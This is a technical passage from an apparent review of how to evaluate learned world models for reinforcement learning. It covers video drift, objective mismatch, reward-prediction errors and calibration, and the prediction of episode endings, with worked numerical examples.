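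The adaptive model matched the accuracy of the 32-step model with 72% fewer rollout steps in training. A model that followed the same schedule of rollout lengths without measuring disagreement was just as accurate, so the benefit came from the schedule, which the disagreement measure had helped to find.

### Kinds of drift

Video models often lose fine detail slowly. Huang, Kaushik and colleagues gave their model four real frames of the shooting game Counter-Strike and had it generate 46 more. The model preserved the scene's layout and the camera's motion, but errors built up in the weapons and surface textures, and perceptual error (LPIPS) rose gradually. More denoising steps per frame reduced the error throughout the rollout.

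Objects can vanish while they are out of sight. In one test from *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), a screen should pass in front of three objects and then reveal them. The video generator Seedance 2.5 instead moved the screen through an empty area, from which the three objects suddenly appeared. Scenery can also change while it is out of view. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) shows the model SANA-WM generating different murals and shopfronts when the camera returns to an alley.

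*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) reports that the best of three models brought an object back into view in 73% of clips, but the returned objects often had errors in their state. These errors were worse for objects that changed shape in place than for objects that moved. A change in place lowered the overall visual integrity score by only 0.029, so a general quality score would barely reflect these errors.

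Actions may also have no effect on a model's predictions. In a *WorldRoamBench* example, the model Yume 1.5 kept moving forward when commanded to go backward and then left. Huang, Kaushik and colleagues tested for this by replacing the real actions with zeros or random ones in a task where an agent pushes a block to a goal. In one model, the final squared distance from the goal was 0.014 with the real actions, 0.075 with zeros and 0.081 with random actions. In another model, with a different image encoder, it was 0.834 in all three cases. A planner using the first model reached the goal in 25% of attempts, and a planner using the second never did.

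Actions can also lose their effect gradually. *HaM-World* (2026) describes how each prediction can bring different states slightly closer together. After enough steps the states merge, and a planner can no longer tell apart the results of different actions.

Some rollouts become physically impossible. In another *WorldRoamBench* example, a character in Google DeepMind's Genie 3 passes through a corridor wall into the vegetation behind it. For robot video, *MiraBench* (2026) found a 69% rate of severe object interpenetration, compared with at most 14% for faults in motion. Smooth movement is therefore weak evidence that a model handles contact correctly.

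A model can avoid one kind of drift and still suffer badly from another. *LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 interactive video models on tasks designed to last 60 to 180 seconds. The generated scenes have no real recording to compare them with, so the scores compare frames within the video, check the camera's movement against the commands, or come from a language model acting as judge. Cosmos 3 kept its subjects and backgrounds the most consistent, but it followed only 24% of commands to rotate the camera. It also showed the least motion, which makes consistency easier. Matrix-Game 2.0 followed 90% of rotation commands but scored 2 out of 100 for physical plausibility. It and Lyra 2.0 both scored about 79 for subject consistency, but when the camera returned to an earlier place, Lyra scored 80 for resemblance to the original view and Matrix-Game 2.0 scored 25.

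*WorldCycle* (2026) measures drift without comparing against a recording, by using actions that should return the camera to its starting point. It extends these loops from 125 to 253 and 381 frames to see how the error grows. A model that ignored the actions and showed a still picture would also end where it started, so a loop test needs a separate check that the model responds to actions.

### When the policy changes

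*Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of distribution shift while training agents with MBPO, which uses short model rollouts from real states. The world model was tested on 1,000 real steps from the current policy and 1,000 from each earlier policy. On the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper, it was less accurate on the current policy's steps than on the steps from all policies combined. Training the model on the stored data until it stopped improving did little to reduce its error on new data.

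Their alternative, policy-adapted dynamics model learning (PDML), trains the model more often on data from policies that resemble the current one. An earlier policy's weight is proportional to 1/ξ, where ξ estimates the total variation distance between its action probabilities and the current policy's. A policy at a distance of 0.1 gets four times the weight of one at 0.4. The current policy's data always get the largest weight, but the older data remain useful because each policy takes only a few steps in the real environment.

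PDML reduced the one-step error for the current policy on three tasks, and on Hopper it also reduced compounding error over 20 rollouts. Average returns rose from 3,126 to 3,641 on Hopper, from 4,366 to 5,304 on Walker2d and from 4,148 to 5,885 on Humanoid. Simply giving more weight to recent data helped less, with an average return of at most 5,198 on Humanoid. Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues warn that an adapted model may generalise less well, which would be a drawback in a simulator used to compare many policies.

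### Why better predictions may not give better policies

Lower error came with higher returns in the PDML experiments, but it doesn't always. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) explains that a model is trained to predict the recorded data well, whereas an agent's return depends on whether the predictions lead to good actions. A small error at a critical moment can affect the return more than large errors in states the agent never visits.

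"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" measured the likelihood that learned models gave to real next states and the reward a planner earned with each model. It tested 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a cart and 2,400 models of HalfCheetah. The planner tended to earn more reward with models that gave a higher likelihood to recordings of expert behaviour. There was no clear relationship between likelihood and reward when the data came from across the whole range of states.

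They then deliberately made one of the pole-balancing models worse for planning. An optimiser changed only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the planner's reward, with a large penalty if the model's likelihood fell. The reward dropped from 176 to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. In the planned actions they plotted, the main difference was a single peak around step 25. The experiment shows that a model with a good likelihood score can still be bad for planning, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

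*Mismatched No More* explains that the mismatch can work in either direction: an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. Lambert, Amos and colleagues gave more weight in training to steps near an expert's path. This helped when training data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Wei, Lambert and colleagues later surveyed several other families of solutions in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and concluded that the best way to learn the model is still unresolved.

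Larger models and more computing power have not removed the problem. *Scaling to Adapt* tested two environments. In one, a grid world with hidden rules, more computing power kept lowering the training loss, but navigation success fell at the highest budgets. Perfect decoding of the predicted states and perfect scoring of their distance to the goal could raise success, but it still fell at those budgets. Overfitting probably caused part of the decline, since the test used combinations of rules absent from training.

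Even long accuracy tests do not reliably show which model will produce better policies. The adaptive model of ANYmal D had a 9% lower error than the 32-step model in the 160-step test, but Zymla, Thiele and Pitz found no clear difference between the policies they trained in the two models.

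## Reward predictions that get the order right and the size wrong

A policy learns by comparing rewards, so a large error in the predicted reward can be harmless while a small one can change which policy looks best. The effect depends on the kind of error. A scale error multiplies every reward by the same number, and an offset adds the same amount to each. A spacing error keeps the rewards in the right order but changes the gaps between them. A timing error puts a reward of the right size at the wrong step.

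### Scale and offset

If a model halves every reward in the maze, the returns of 0.90 for the short route and 0.80 for the longer route become 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c also multiplies each policy's average return by c, so the policies keep their ranking even when outcomes are random. A scale error can still affect training, because many learners add a bonus for varied actions, and halving the rewards doubles the bonus's relative weight. A model that halves the reward for reaching the goal but predicts the penalty for each step correctly has made a spacing error instead, because the multiplier doesn't apply to every reward.

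A constant offset b in the predicted reward adds bN to the return of an N-step episode. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. But in the maze, good policies finish early. Suppose the time limit is 200 steps instead of 100. An agent that takes the way round finishes in 20 steps with a return of 0.80, while one that idles until the limit gets −2.00. Adding 0.02 to every predicted reward turns the penalty of 0.01 per step into a bonus of 0.01. The returns become 0.80 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.20 and −2.00 + 200 × 0.02 = 2.00, so idling now has the higher return.

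The ranking reverses once b times the difference in length exceeds the difference in return. In the 200-step example, the threshold for b is 2.80/180, or about 0.016. With the original limit of 100 steps, it is 1.80/80, or about 0.023, so an offset of 0.02 would not reverse the ranking. Discounting also weakens the effect. At a discount of 0.99, the two policies in the 200-step example are worth about 1.01 and 0.87 with the offset, so the agent would still head for the goal.

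A negative offset is dangerous when failure ends the episode. If a robot earns 0.02 per step for standing and a fall ends the episode, subtracting 0.03 from every reward makes falling as soon as possible the best strategy.

Learners that compare attempts within a group remove some of these errors. If the model gives each attempt a single score, subtracting the group's average cancels any offset the attempts share, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any scale factor they share. An offset added at every step doesn't cancel, because it adds up to more in longer attempts.

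### Spacing

Suppose three attempts at a task earn 0, 0.8 and 1 in the real environment. Their average is 0.6, so the middle attempt has an advantage of +0.2 and the learner makes its actions more likely. If a model predicts 0, 0.2 and 1, the order is still right, but the average falls to 0.4 and the middle attempt's advantage becomes −0.2, so the learner makes a fairly good attempt less likely. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, use this example to show that advantages depend on more than the order of the rewards. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards would change its size but not its sign.

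Wrong spacing can also change which policy looks best. Suppose one policy always earns 0.8, while another earns either 0 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. If the model predicts 0.2 in place of 0.8, the three rewards stay in the right order, but the second policy now looks better. The right order is enough when an agent chooses between outcomes that are certain and have one reward each, but not when it has to add rewards up or average them. Averaging on a logarithmic scale, as the first DreamerV3 reward head did, causes the same kind of error.

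Some training methods teach mainly the order of rewards. One reward predictor in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) learns from pairs of samples with different rewards. The ranking loss pushes the model to give the sample with the higher reward a higher score, but the pair doesn't indicate how much the real rewards differed.

Other methods set the spacing between reward levels by convention. For robot tasks, *WoVR* (2026) trains a model to sort short image sequences into 11 levels of progress. Every moment of a failed attempt gets level 0. In a successful attempt, the success gets level 10 and the moments before it get levels 1 to 9, rising as it gets closer in time. A moment halfway to success therefore gets about level 5, even if the hard part is still to come. The levels put the moments of a successful attempt in time order, but equal steps between levels needn't mean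 equal gains in the chance of success.

### Timing

Suppose a reward of 1 arrives at step 10 and the model predicts it at step 11. The prediction is off by 1 at both steps, so the total squared error is 2. Predicting no reward would give an error of only 1. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) proposes that this is why reward heads often leave out rare rewards. In a simulated desk task with a reward of 300 for each completed subtask, DreamerV3's reward head did not reliably detect the second completion, and the agent got stuck after the first subtask.

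This comparison leaves out a third option, which is to spread an uncertain reward over the possible steps. If a reward of 1 is equally likely to arrive at step 10 or step 11, predicting 0.5 at both gives a squared error of only 0.5 and the correct total. Since spreading the reward lowers the squared error, squared error can't fully explain why a reward head leaves the reward out. The logarithmic scale of the first DreamerV3 reward head may explain part of it. If a reward of 300 is equally likely at any of ten steps, the correct prediction is 30 at each, but averaging on the logarithmic scale gives only 0.77.

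DreamSmooth spreads each recorded reward over neighbouring steps before training, with weights that add up to 1. For example, it can turn a reward of 1 into nine rewards of 0.11. Predicting the whole series one step late then gives a total squared error of about 0.025, which is lower than the 0.11 from predicting zero reward at every step.

With smoothing, DreamerV3 learned faster and scored higher on the desk task, on turning a block in a robot hand, and on loading rocks into a truck. Enlarging the reward network barely helped on the desk task. Training more often on sequences that contained large rewards helped, but less than smoothing did, so the rarity of those rewards was only part of the problem.

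On Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, smoothing improved the detection of 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents ever reached. But agents trained with Gaussian or uniform smoothing, two of the three kinds, played worse than agents trained without smoothing.

The detection test was also easier to pass with smoothing. A prediction counted as a detection if it exceeded half the target value at the right step. Without smoothing, the target for an achievement was 1, so the prediction had to exceed 0.5. Gaussian smoothing with a standard deviation of 3 steps lowered the peak for an isolated achievement to about 0.13, so a prediction of 0.07 was enough. A head trained without smoothing that spread the reward evenly over three steps would have failed the test despite predicting the right total.

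Lee and colleagues suspect that the agents played poorly because the model predicted rewards that never came. Gaussian and uniform smoothing place part of a reward before the step that earns it, so the reward head has to predict success in advance and is sometimes wrong. To test this, they compared three versions of uniform smoothing. Agents played best when the smoothed reward began at the step that earned it, less well when it was spread to both sides of that step, and worst when it came only at and before that step.

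Paying a reward late also has a theoretical advantage. A result known as potential-based reward shaping says that the best policy stays the same if the reward r becomes

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is a bounded function of the state. When a learner adds up the discounted rewards of an episode, the Φ of each state along the way appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the two cancel. What remains is the Φ of the first state, which the agent's actions don't affect, and the Φ of the last, which must be zero if the episode terminates there. Lee and colleagues prove that smoothing with only past rewards has this form, if the state includes the history. But when earning the reward ends the episode, the later instalments never arrive. In the maze, spreading the goal reward over five steps in this way would pay only a fifth of it.

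In *SLOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested smoothing on simulated robot tasks that reward only success, and found no significant gain over the same agent without smoothing. The tasks on which DreamSmooth had helped most also gave frequent small rewards that guided the agent. Spreading the reward for a single success over nearby steps does not guide an agent that is still far from the goal.

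A perfectly accurate reward head has the same limitation when no plan reaches the goal within the planning horizon. It correctly predicts zero reward for every plan, so the planner can't use the rewards to choose between them. SLOPE therefore uses the shaping formula with a multiple of the agent's own value estimate as Φ, and trains that estimate to be slightly optimistic. On ManiSkill3, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, SLOPE succeeded in 92.0% of attempts on average, compared with 55.0% for MoDem, the training method it builds on.

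In that version, the reward head learns the shaped reward, so it no longer predicts the environment's reward. When Li and colleagues combined SLOPE with DreamerV3, they trained the reward head on real rewards and added the shaping term only when training the value estimate. A simulator for evaluating policies needs the second approach, because its predicted return should be a sum of real rewards.

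*Optimistic World Models* (2026) changes the dynamics instead, adding a loss that shifts the predicted transitions towards higher rewards. It still lists DreamerV3 among the agents that do poorly when rewards are rare. The added optimism encourages exploration, but it would be a fault in a model used to estimate a policy's real return.

### Total rewards in Atari games

Adding up the rewards makes a test less sensitive to timing. In *A Deep Learning Approach for Joint Video Frame and Reward Prediction*, Leibfried, Kushman and Hofmann (2017) trained one network to predict both the next frame and the reward in five Atari games. For 1,000 recorded stretches of play per game, they ran the recorded actions through the network for up to 100 steps of four frames each and compared the predicted total reward with the real one.

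In Freeway, the predicted total reward was exactly right in about 80% of cases after 51 steps (204 frames, or 3.4 seconds of play). In Q*bert, it was right in about 60%. Seaquest was the hardest game, with submarines and divers entering the screen at random. There, the total was right in only about 40% of cases after 26 steps. In all five games, the model did substantially better than drawing rewards at random with the right frequencies.

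The model usually predicted too little reward. Leibfried and colleagues suggest this is because the recorded player was aiming at objects in the real game. If the model fails to predict a submarine, the recorded shot hits nothing in the rollout and earns no reward. An agent that chose its own actions could aim at whatever the model did predict, so replaying fixed actions may explain part of the shortfall. In one of three training runs on Freeway, however, the model began to predict far too much reward after 30 to 40 steps.

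A correct total reward can also hide errors. In one Seaquest example, the model predicted a reward one step off, which doesn't affect the total over any period that includes both steps. Leibfried and colleagues also turned every positive reward in the training data into 1, so small and large gains counted the same. A model with perfect totals could therefore still mislead an agent about which action earns the higher game score.

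In another experiment, a reward head that used features trained only to predict frames did worse than both a head trained jointly with frame prediction and a separate reward network. Frame prediction can evidently leave out small details on which the reward depends.

### Reward accuracy and task performance

*Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues at Google, 2020) examined whether models that predict rewards more accurately lead to better agents. It compared five model designs on seven simulated control tasks. One design predicted only rewards, and the other four also predicted images. A planner searched for the actions with the highest predicted reward, so no separately trained policy complicated the comparison.

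When all five designs learned from the same recordings, those with lower reward error tended to score higher on five of the seven tasks. On a running task, the correlation between error and score was −0.98. These correlations are rough because each task had only five models, but they are consistent with the idea that better reward predictions help an agent plan.

The pattern did not hold when the agents collected their own data. Babaeizadeh, Saffar and their team varied the size of two model designs and again compared reward error with score. In 10 of the 14 combinations of design and task, models with a larger reward error tended to score higher. Image error predicted score better, with a correlation below −0.7 between the two in eight of the 14 combinations. On a few tasks all the models scored about the same, so the correlations there mean little.

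In *Evaluating Design Trade-offs in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Babaeizadeh and Erhan (2021) attribute the difference to exploration. A model that closely fits the rewards seen so far can keep the planner in familiar states, while one that wrongly expects a high reward elsewhere sends the agent to new states, where it collects data that can improve the next model. The same error would be harmful in a fixed simulator, which gets no new data to correct it.

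The way the study measured error may also have weakened the link. The planner compared action sequences of equal length, so adding the same constant to every predicted reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, would have raised the reward error without changing the chosen actions. The comparison on shared recordings uses the median error, which is a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare rewards. If fewer than half the steps carry a reward, a reward head that always predicts zero has a median error of zero.

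### Calibrating predicted scores with real runs

Real rewards take especially large amounts of compute to obtain for agents that do machine-learning research, because scoring an attempt can require training a model. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) presents WMRL (world model RL), which replaces most of these scoring runs with predictions. The agent writes code for data-science competitions, and the language model that predicts the results is identical to the agent before training. Each solution's score is its percentile on the competition's leaderboard, expressed from 0 to 1.

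Yang and colleagues write the predicted score as

r̂ = r + b + ξ

where r is the real score, b is a systematic error and ξ is random noise with a mean of zero. They prove a bound on how far training can end from the best possible score. In the bound, the noise term shrinks as the learner takes smaller steps. The bias term depends on neither the size nor the number of steps, so the bound gives no reason to expect that more training will overcome the bias. Only differences in bias within a group of attempts matter, however, because a shared bias cancels in the advantages.

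To correct the bias, WMRL runs the code for about 10% of the groups, which gives pairs of predicted and real scores. It then finds the function f that minimises

Σ (f(r̂) − r)²

among all functions that never decrease. This method is called isotonic regression. Suppose predictions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to real scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The best fit gives 0.1 to the first and 0.3, the average of the real scores, to the other two.

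WMRL applies f to the predicted scores before it calculates advantages. It fits f once it has 200 pairs, then refits it after every 64 new pairs because the model's errors can change as the agent learns. It also gives the executed groups up to four times the weight of the others, and this weight is higher when the calibrated scores agree poorly with the real ones.

For an agent with 9 billion parameters, the average leaderboard percentiles on tasks outside the training set were:

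| Source of rewards in training | MLE-Dojo (14 tasks) | DSBench (60 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real execution | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions and some real runs, uncorrected | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| The same with calibration | 19.4 | 31.7 |
| The same with calibration and weighting | 21.6 | 32.8 |

The full WMRL method took 349 GPU-hours, compared with 1,174 for training on real execution. Adding real runs without using them to correct the predictions was not enough to match real execution, so the correction accounted for much of the benefit. The methods ranked in the same order with a 4-billion-parameter agent. The gains were not uniform, since the larger agent scored 39.2 with WMRL and 40.4 with real execution on DSBench's regression tasks.

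Calibration can't repair a wrong order. If the world model rates a broken program above a working one, a calibration function that never decreases can at best give them the same score. It also can't separate solutions that received the same prediction but have different real scores. If the executed runs include none from some range of scores, the fit in that range is a guess. Yang and colleagues' guarantee therefore assumes that the executed runs cover every level of real score, and that the model's average prediction rises from each level to the next.

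Some outcomes also depend on chance and can't be predicted from the code alone. In these cases, calibration can give the right average for similar solutions but not the result of a particular run. WMRL therefore gives more weight to the executed groups, which makes it more like ordinary training on real rewards.

Calibration can sharply change what the learner does even when it preserves the order of the scores. In one group of attempts at an online shopping task, Mao and colleagues found that calibration lowered the top scores from 1 to 0.756 and another attempt's score from 0.833 to 0.048, which changed that attempt's advantage from +0.20 to −1.07. The new score may be better on average, since the real reward in their experiments was 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise, but it could be wrong for that attempt. Across 240 groups, calibration also turned 257 pairs of unequal scores into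 ties, which removed any real differences between them from the learner's training signal.

In this task, the corrections helped only with the smaller number of real checks. With a random quarter of the groups checked, success on 200 test tasks was 54.5% with calibration and weighting and 47.0% without them. With half the groups checked, it was 54.0% with them and 57.5% without. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the reversal may be partly chance, but it is a reason to test calibration on each new task.

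### What to report about predicted rewards

An average error can't distinguish harmless reward errors from harmful ones. Suppose four attempts have real scores of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, and four models predict them as follows:

| Predicted scores | Mean absolute error | Sign agreement | Rank correlation | Slope | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 (scale) | 0.28 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
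| 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 (offset) | 0.20 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 (spacing) | 0.23 | 3 of 4 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 0, 0.8, 0.4, 1.0 (wrong order) | 0.20 | 2 of 4 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

A learner that divides advantages by their standard deviation would learn exactly the same from the first model's scores as from the real ones, even though that model has the largest average error. The last model ties for the smallest error, but its scores would give two of the four attempts advantages with the wrong sign.

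Sign agreement is the share of attempts whose advantage has the same sign under the predicted and real scores. It is the measure closest to what a group-relative learner uses. Groups in which all real or all predicted scores are equal should be counted separately, because their advantages are zero. Rank correlation measures how well the model orders attempts from best to worst, which matters when a planner uses the predictions to pick one option from several.

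The slope and offset come from fitting a straight line, real score = offset + slope × predicted score. A perfect model has a slope of 1 and an offset of 0. If the points lie close to some other line with a positive slope, a linear correction will fix the scores. If they follow a curve, the gaps between predicted scores are out of proportion to the real gaps, and the correction has to be nonlinear, as in isotonic regression. If the points scatter widely around the curve, calibration can't help much with individual attempts.

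When rewards are rare, evaluators should report results separately for steps with and without a reward, since a reward head that always predicts zero can otherwise score well. They can test timing by counting a reward as found if the model predicts most of its value within a few steps of when it occurs. They should also count predicted rewards that never occur, since better reward detection in Crafter came with worse play.

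For tasks with many rewards per episode, the error in the return shows whether small errors cancel or accumulate. Evaluators should report both its average, which reveals a consistent bias, and its average absolute value. Plotting the error against episode length helps identify an offset. In the 200-step maze example, the predicted return is 0.40 too high after 20 steps and 4.00 too high after 200, so the line rises by 0.02 per step, which is the offset. The predicted and real totals should cover the same steps, or an error in the predicted ending will look like an error in the reward.

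## Predicting when an episode ends

An episode ends at most once, so recorded data contain very few examples of endings. If every episode ends after 1,000 steps, a model that never predicts an ending is right on 99.9% of steps. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) train a predictor of endings on such data. An episode that terminates at step t gives them t − 1 negative examples and one positive.

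The cause of an ending may also be missing from the observation. Tennenholtz and colleagues study episodes that an outside observer can stop, such as a passenger who interrupts a self-driving car. Each action adds a hidden cost c to a running total, and the chance of a stop at each step is

1 / (1 + exp(b − Σc))

where b sets how tolerant the observer is. With b = 6, a passenger with no complaints so far stops the car with a probability of 0.25% per step. Once the costs have reached 4, the probability is 12%. The road ahead can look the same in both cases, so a model that receives only the last few frames can't tell them apart.

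### Measuring a rare event

Recall is the share of real endings that the model predicts, and precision is the share of predicted endings that are real. Suppose a model predicts 90% of real endings and wrongly predicts an ending on 1% of other steps. In 1,000 steps with one real ending, it makes on average 0.9 correct predictions of an ending and 10 false ones, so its precision is 8%. Its accuracy is 99.0%, which is lower than the accuracy of a model that never predicts an ending.

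A common remedy for rare examples is to give them more weight in the loss, but this changes the probabilities that the model learns. If the true chance of an ending is p and each ending counts w times, the loss is lowest at

p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If the true probability of an ending at each step is p = 0.001 and the loss weights endings by w = 100, the model learns to predict p′ = 9.1% instead of 0.1%. If a simulator sampled endings with that probability, fewer than 1% of rollouts would last 50 steps. Developers can recover the true probability with p = p′ / (p′ + w(1 − p′)). Applying the weight to the whole ending term, as in *TransDreamer*, avoids the problem because endings and other steps keep their relative weight.

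Recall and precision need a tolerance for timing. Without one, an ending predicted a step early counts as both a false alarm and a miss, although it barely affects the return. The error in episode length needs no tolerance. As with the return, evaluators should report both its average and its average absolute value. If half the rollouts end 20 steps early and half end 20 steps late, the average error is zero and the average absolute error is 20. Rollouts that reach the test's time limit without ending give only a minimum for the predicted length, so evaluators should count them separately.

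### False alarms and missed endings

Even a low false alarm rate cuts many long rollouts short. If the model wrongly predicts an ending on 1% of steps, about 60% of 50-step rollouts (0.99⁵⁰) reach full length, and the average length falls to 39.5 steps. Only about one 1,000-step rollout in 23,000 would reach full length. For 90% of 1,000-step rollouts to do so, the false alarm rate must be no more than about one step in 10,000. A one-step test with a few thousand steps is too small to measure a rate that low.

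False alarms cut episodes short, so an agent gets less practice at the later parts of a task. They also favour quick routes over slow ones. In the maze, an agent on the 10-step route has to get through nine steps without a false alarm to collect the goal reward, while an agent on the 20-step route has to get through 19. If the chance of a false alarm is 1% per step, the agent has a 91% chance of doing this on the shorter route and 83% on the longer one.

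A missed ending lets the agent collect rewards after the real episode would have ended. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it walks, and a fall ends the episode. If the model misses the fall, it has to predict what a fallen robot does next, although no recording contains such a step. It may well keep predicting walking and its reward, which at a discount of 0.99 can add as much as 100 to the return. In the maze, an agent could step off the goal and return to collect the reward again. If the model missed a quarter of arrivals at random, an agent that kept returning would collect an average of 1/0.75 = 1.33 goal rewards per episode.

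When future rewards are positive, predicting an ending that doesn't happen makes a policy look worse than it is, and missing a real ending makes it look better. Training therefore tends to steer the policy toward endings the model misses. A model that recognises 99% of the falls in its recordings can still fail badly if the policy learns to fall in a way the model doesn't recognise. Recall on old recordings doesn't measure this, so evaluators also need to test the model on endings that the trained policy reaches.

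### Time limits recorded as endings

Many recorded episodes stop at a time limit. If the data mark these stops as terminations, the model has to learn to predict endings that nothing in the task causes. With a limit of 1,000 steps, for example, a walking robot looks the same at step 1,000 as at step 400, so a model without a step counter can only learn the average rate of one ending per 1,000 steps.

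That is enough to distort value estimates. With a reward of 1 per step and DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, endless walking has a value of 333. A false ending probability of 0.001 lowers the effective discount to 0.996 and the value to 250. With recordings cut at 300 steps, the value falls to 158.

The false probability also depends on the policy that made the recording. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that can stay at its starting point or leave. If the agent stays for all T steps, the starting point appears to end the episode with probability 1/T, but if it always leaves at once, the starting point appears never to end the episode. A world model trained on such recordings would learn a probability that reflects the old policy's behavior and apply it to every new policy.

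Pardo and colleagues tested the usual remedy, which is to add the estimated value of the last state when an episode stops at a time limit. Their first test was a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of three steps. An agent that treated the limit as a true ending went to the nearest goal, while one that added the estimated value learned to go to the more valuable goal, which is the best policy without a limit. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, an agent trained with the remedy on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same change, particularly on Ant and HalfCheetah, whose episodes reach the limit more often.

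These experiments used ordinary environments rather than learned world models. For a world model, the solution is to label only terminations as endings, not time-limit cutoffs. This is harder if a dataset has only one flag for both. In that case, the time limit can be inferred from a cluster of episodes with exactly the same length, though a few of those episodes may have ended naturally on the last step.

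In some tasks, the time limit is part of the task. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, an agent has 40 actions to complete a text task, and running out counts as failure, with no value added for later steps. The agent's input includes a step counter, so it can tell when it is on the last step. Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the agent the remaining time in such tasks. With this input, their Hopper agent learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance but would have led to a fall if the episode had continued.

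### Where the ending signal comes from

The most direct way to predict when an episode ends is to apply a hand-written rule to the predicted state. Janner and colleagues' code for MBPO ends a Hopper rollout when the predicted height of the body drops to 0.7 metres or the body leans by 0.2 radians or more, the same limits that the real environment uses. HalfCheetah has no such rule because its episodes never terminate.

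A rule needs no examples of endings and can detect falls that are absent from the recorded data, but errors in the predicted state can make its result wrong. Suppose Hopper crouches at a height of 0.75 metres and the predicted height has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres. The prediction would fall below the 0.7-metre limit on 0.6% of steps, so 27% of 50-step rollouts would end falsely if the errors were independent. A model that consistently predicts the height too high would miss some falls. MBPO's short rollouts limit both problems. The approach also requires someone to know the rule and the model to predict the quantities in it, which rules out most websites and many tasks seen through a camera.

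The usual alternative is a learned head that outputs the probability of an ending, trained with the two-outcome loss described earlier. DWELL has a small network for this, although its main loss does not include the ending. Li and colleagues list a different rule for stopping an imagined episode in each environment. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, the episode ends once the predicted probability of success reaches 0.497. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses ice with holes in it, the episode ends when the model predicts that the agent has reached the goal or a hole. In household tasks, it ends after a fixed number of steps. Li and colleagues report how often the agents succeed but not how accurate these endings are.

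In the Sokoban version, the same probability also triggers the reward for success. If the model wrongly predicts an ending, the agent receives a false reward and the episode stops before later steps might have exposed the mistake.

MuZero has no output for predicting endings. Its search can continue past the end of a game, and training teaches the network to treat the final state as absorbing, so that its predicted value stays the same however many further moves the search tries. This suits a planner that needs only values, but small errors can add up. If a network predicts a reward of 0.01 per step after the end, an endless continuation at a discount of 0.99 is worth 1, as much as reaching the goal in the maze. A model without an ending output also can't supply the "done" value that an ordinary environment returns, and an evaluator can't calculate recall or precision because there is no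 predicted ending to compare with the real one.

Video models often leave the ending to a separate judge. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *World-Env*, use a vision-language model to watch predicted videos of a robot arm. The judge receives 32 frames and the instruction, and a small trained head turns its internal representation into a probability that the task is complete. Training uses a label for every frame, which is 1 from the moment of success onwards. A probability above 0.5 ends the episode and also serves as its reward. The results depend on that threshold:

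| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 66.7% | 100% | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| 0.8 | 90.0% | 64.2% | 85.0% |

Xiao and colleagues don't give the size of this test, but all their figures are consistent with 40 clips, 14 of them successful. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge would have found 13 of the 14 successes and raised two false alarms on the other 26 clips. One more missed success would lower recall by 7 points, so the figures are rough. Successes would also be far more common in such a test than in an actual rollout, where the judge runs after every step and could raise a false alarm each time.

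When this judge ends an episode by mistake, it always records a false success. The episode then gets a reward above 0.5, while one that runs to the time limit gets 0.5 or less, so a policy can gain by producing videos that the judge misclassifies as successes. The judge also can't detect failure, so after a robot knocks an object out of reach, the rollout continues until time runs out.

The ending matters for robots partly because a robot that keeps moving after it succeeds can undo the task. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a robot puts a bottle on a cabinet and then spoils the result. They compared policies on LIBERO, a simulated set of manipulation tasks, with and without the simulator's signal that the task was complete. Without it, the success rate of the policy they started from fell from 74.9% to 63.1%, because it kept acting until the time limit. The success rate of their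 trained policy, which the judge stopped, fell from 79.6% to 74.9%. This drop was zero on the long tasks and about 9 points on the tasks that test spatial reasoning. It suggests that the judge stopped some episodes at the wrong time or not at all.

In text environments, the observation can include a message that the episode has ended. ScienceWorld prints a marker when a task is complete or has failed, so a language model that predicts the next observation also predicts whether the episode ends and how. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* uses such a model in its method, WM-PPO, to compare possible actions. An action gets a value of 1 if the predicted text marks the task as complete and 0 if it marks the task as failed. Otherwise a separate network, the critic, estimates the chance of success from the predicted state. The model generates only its most likely response,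 so the prediction can omit a 40% chance of failure.

### Soft truncation

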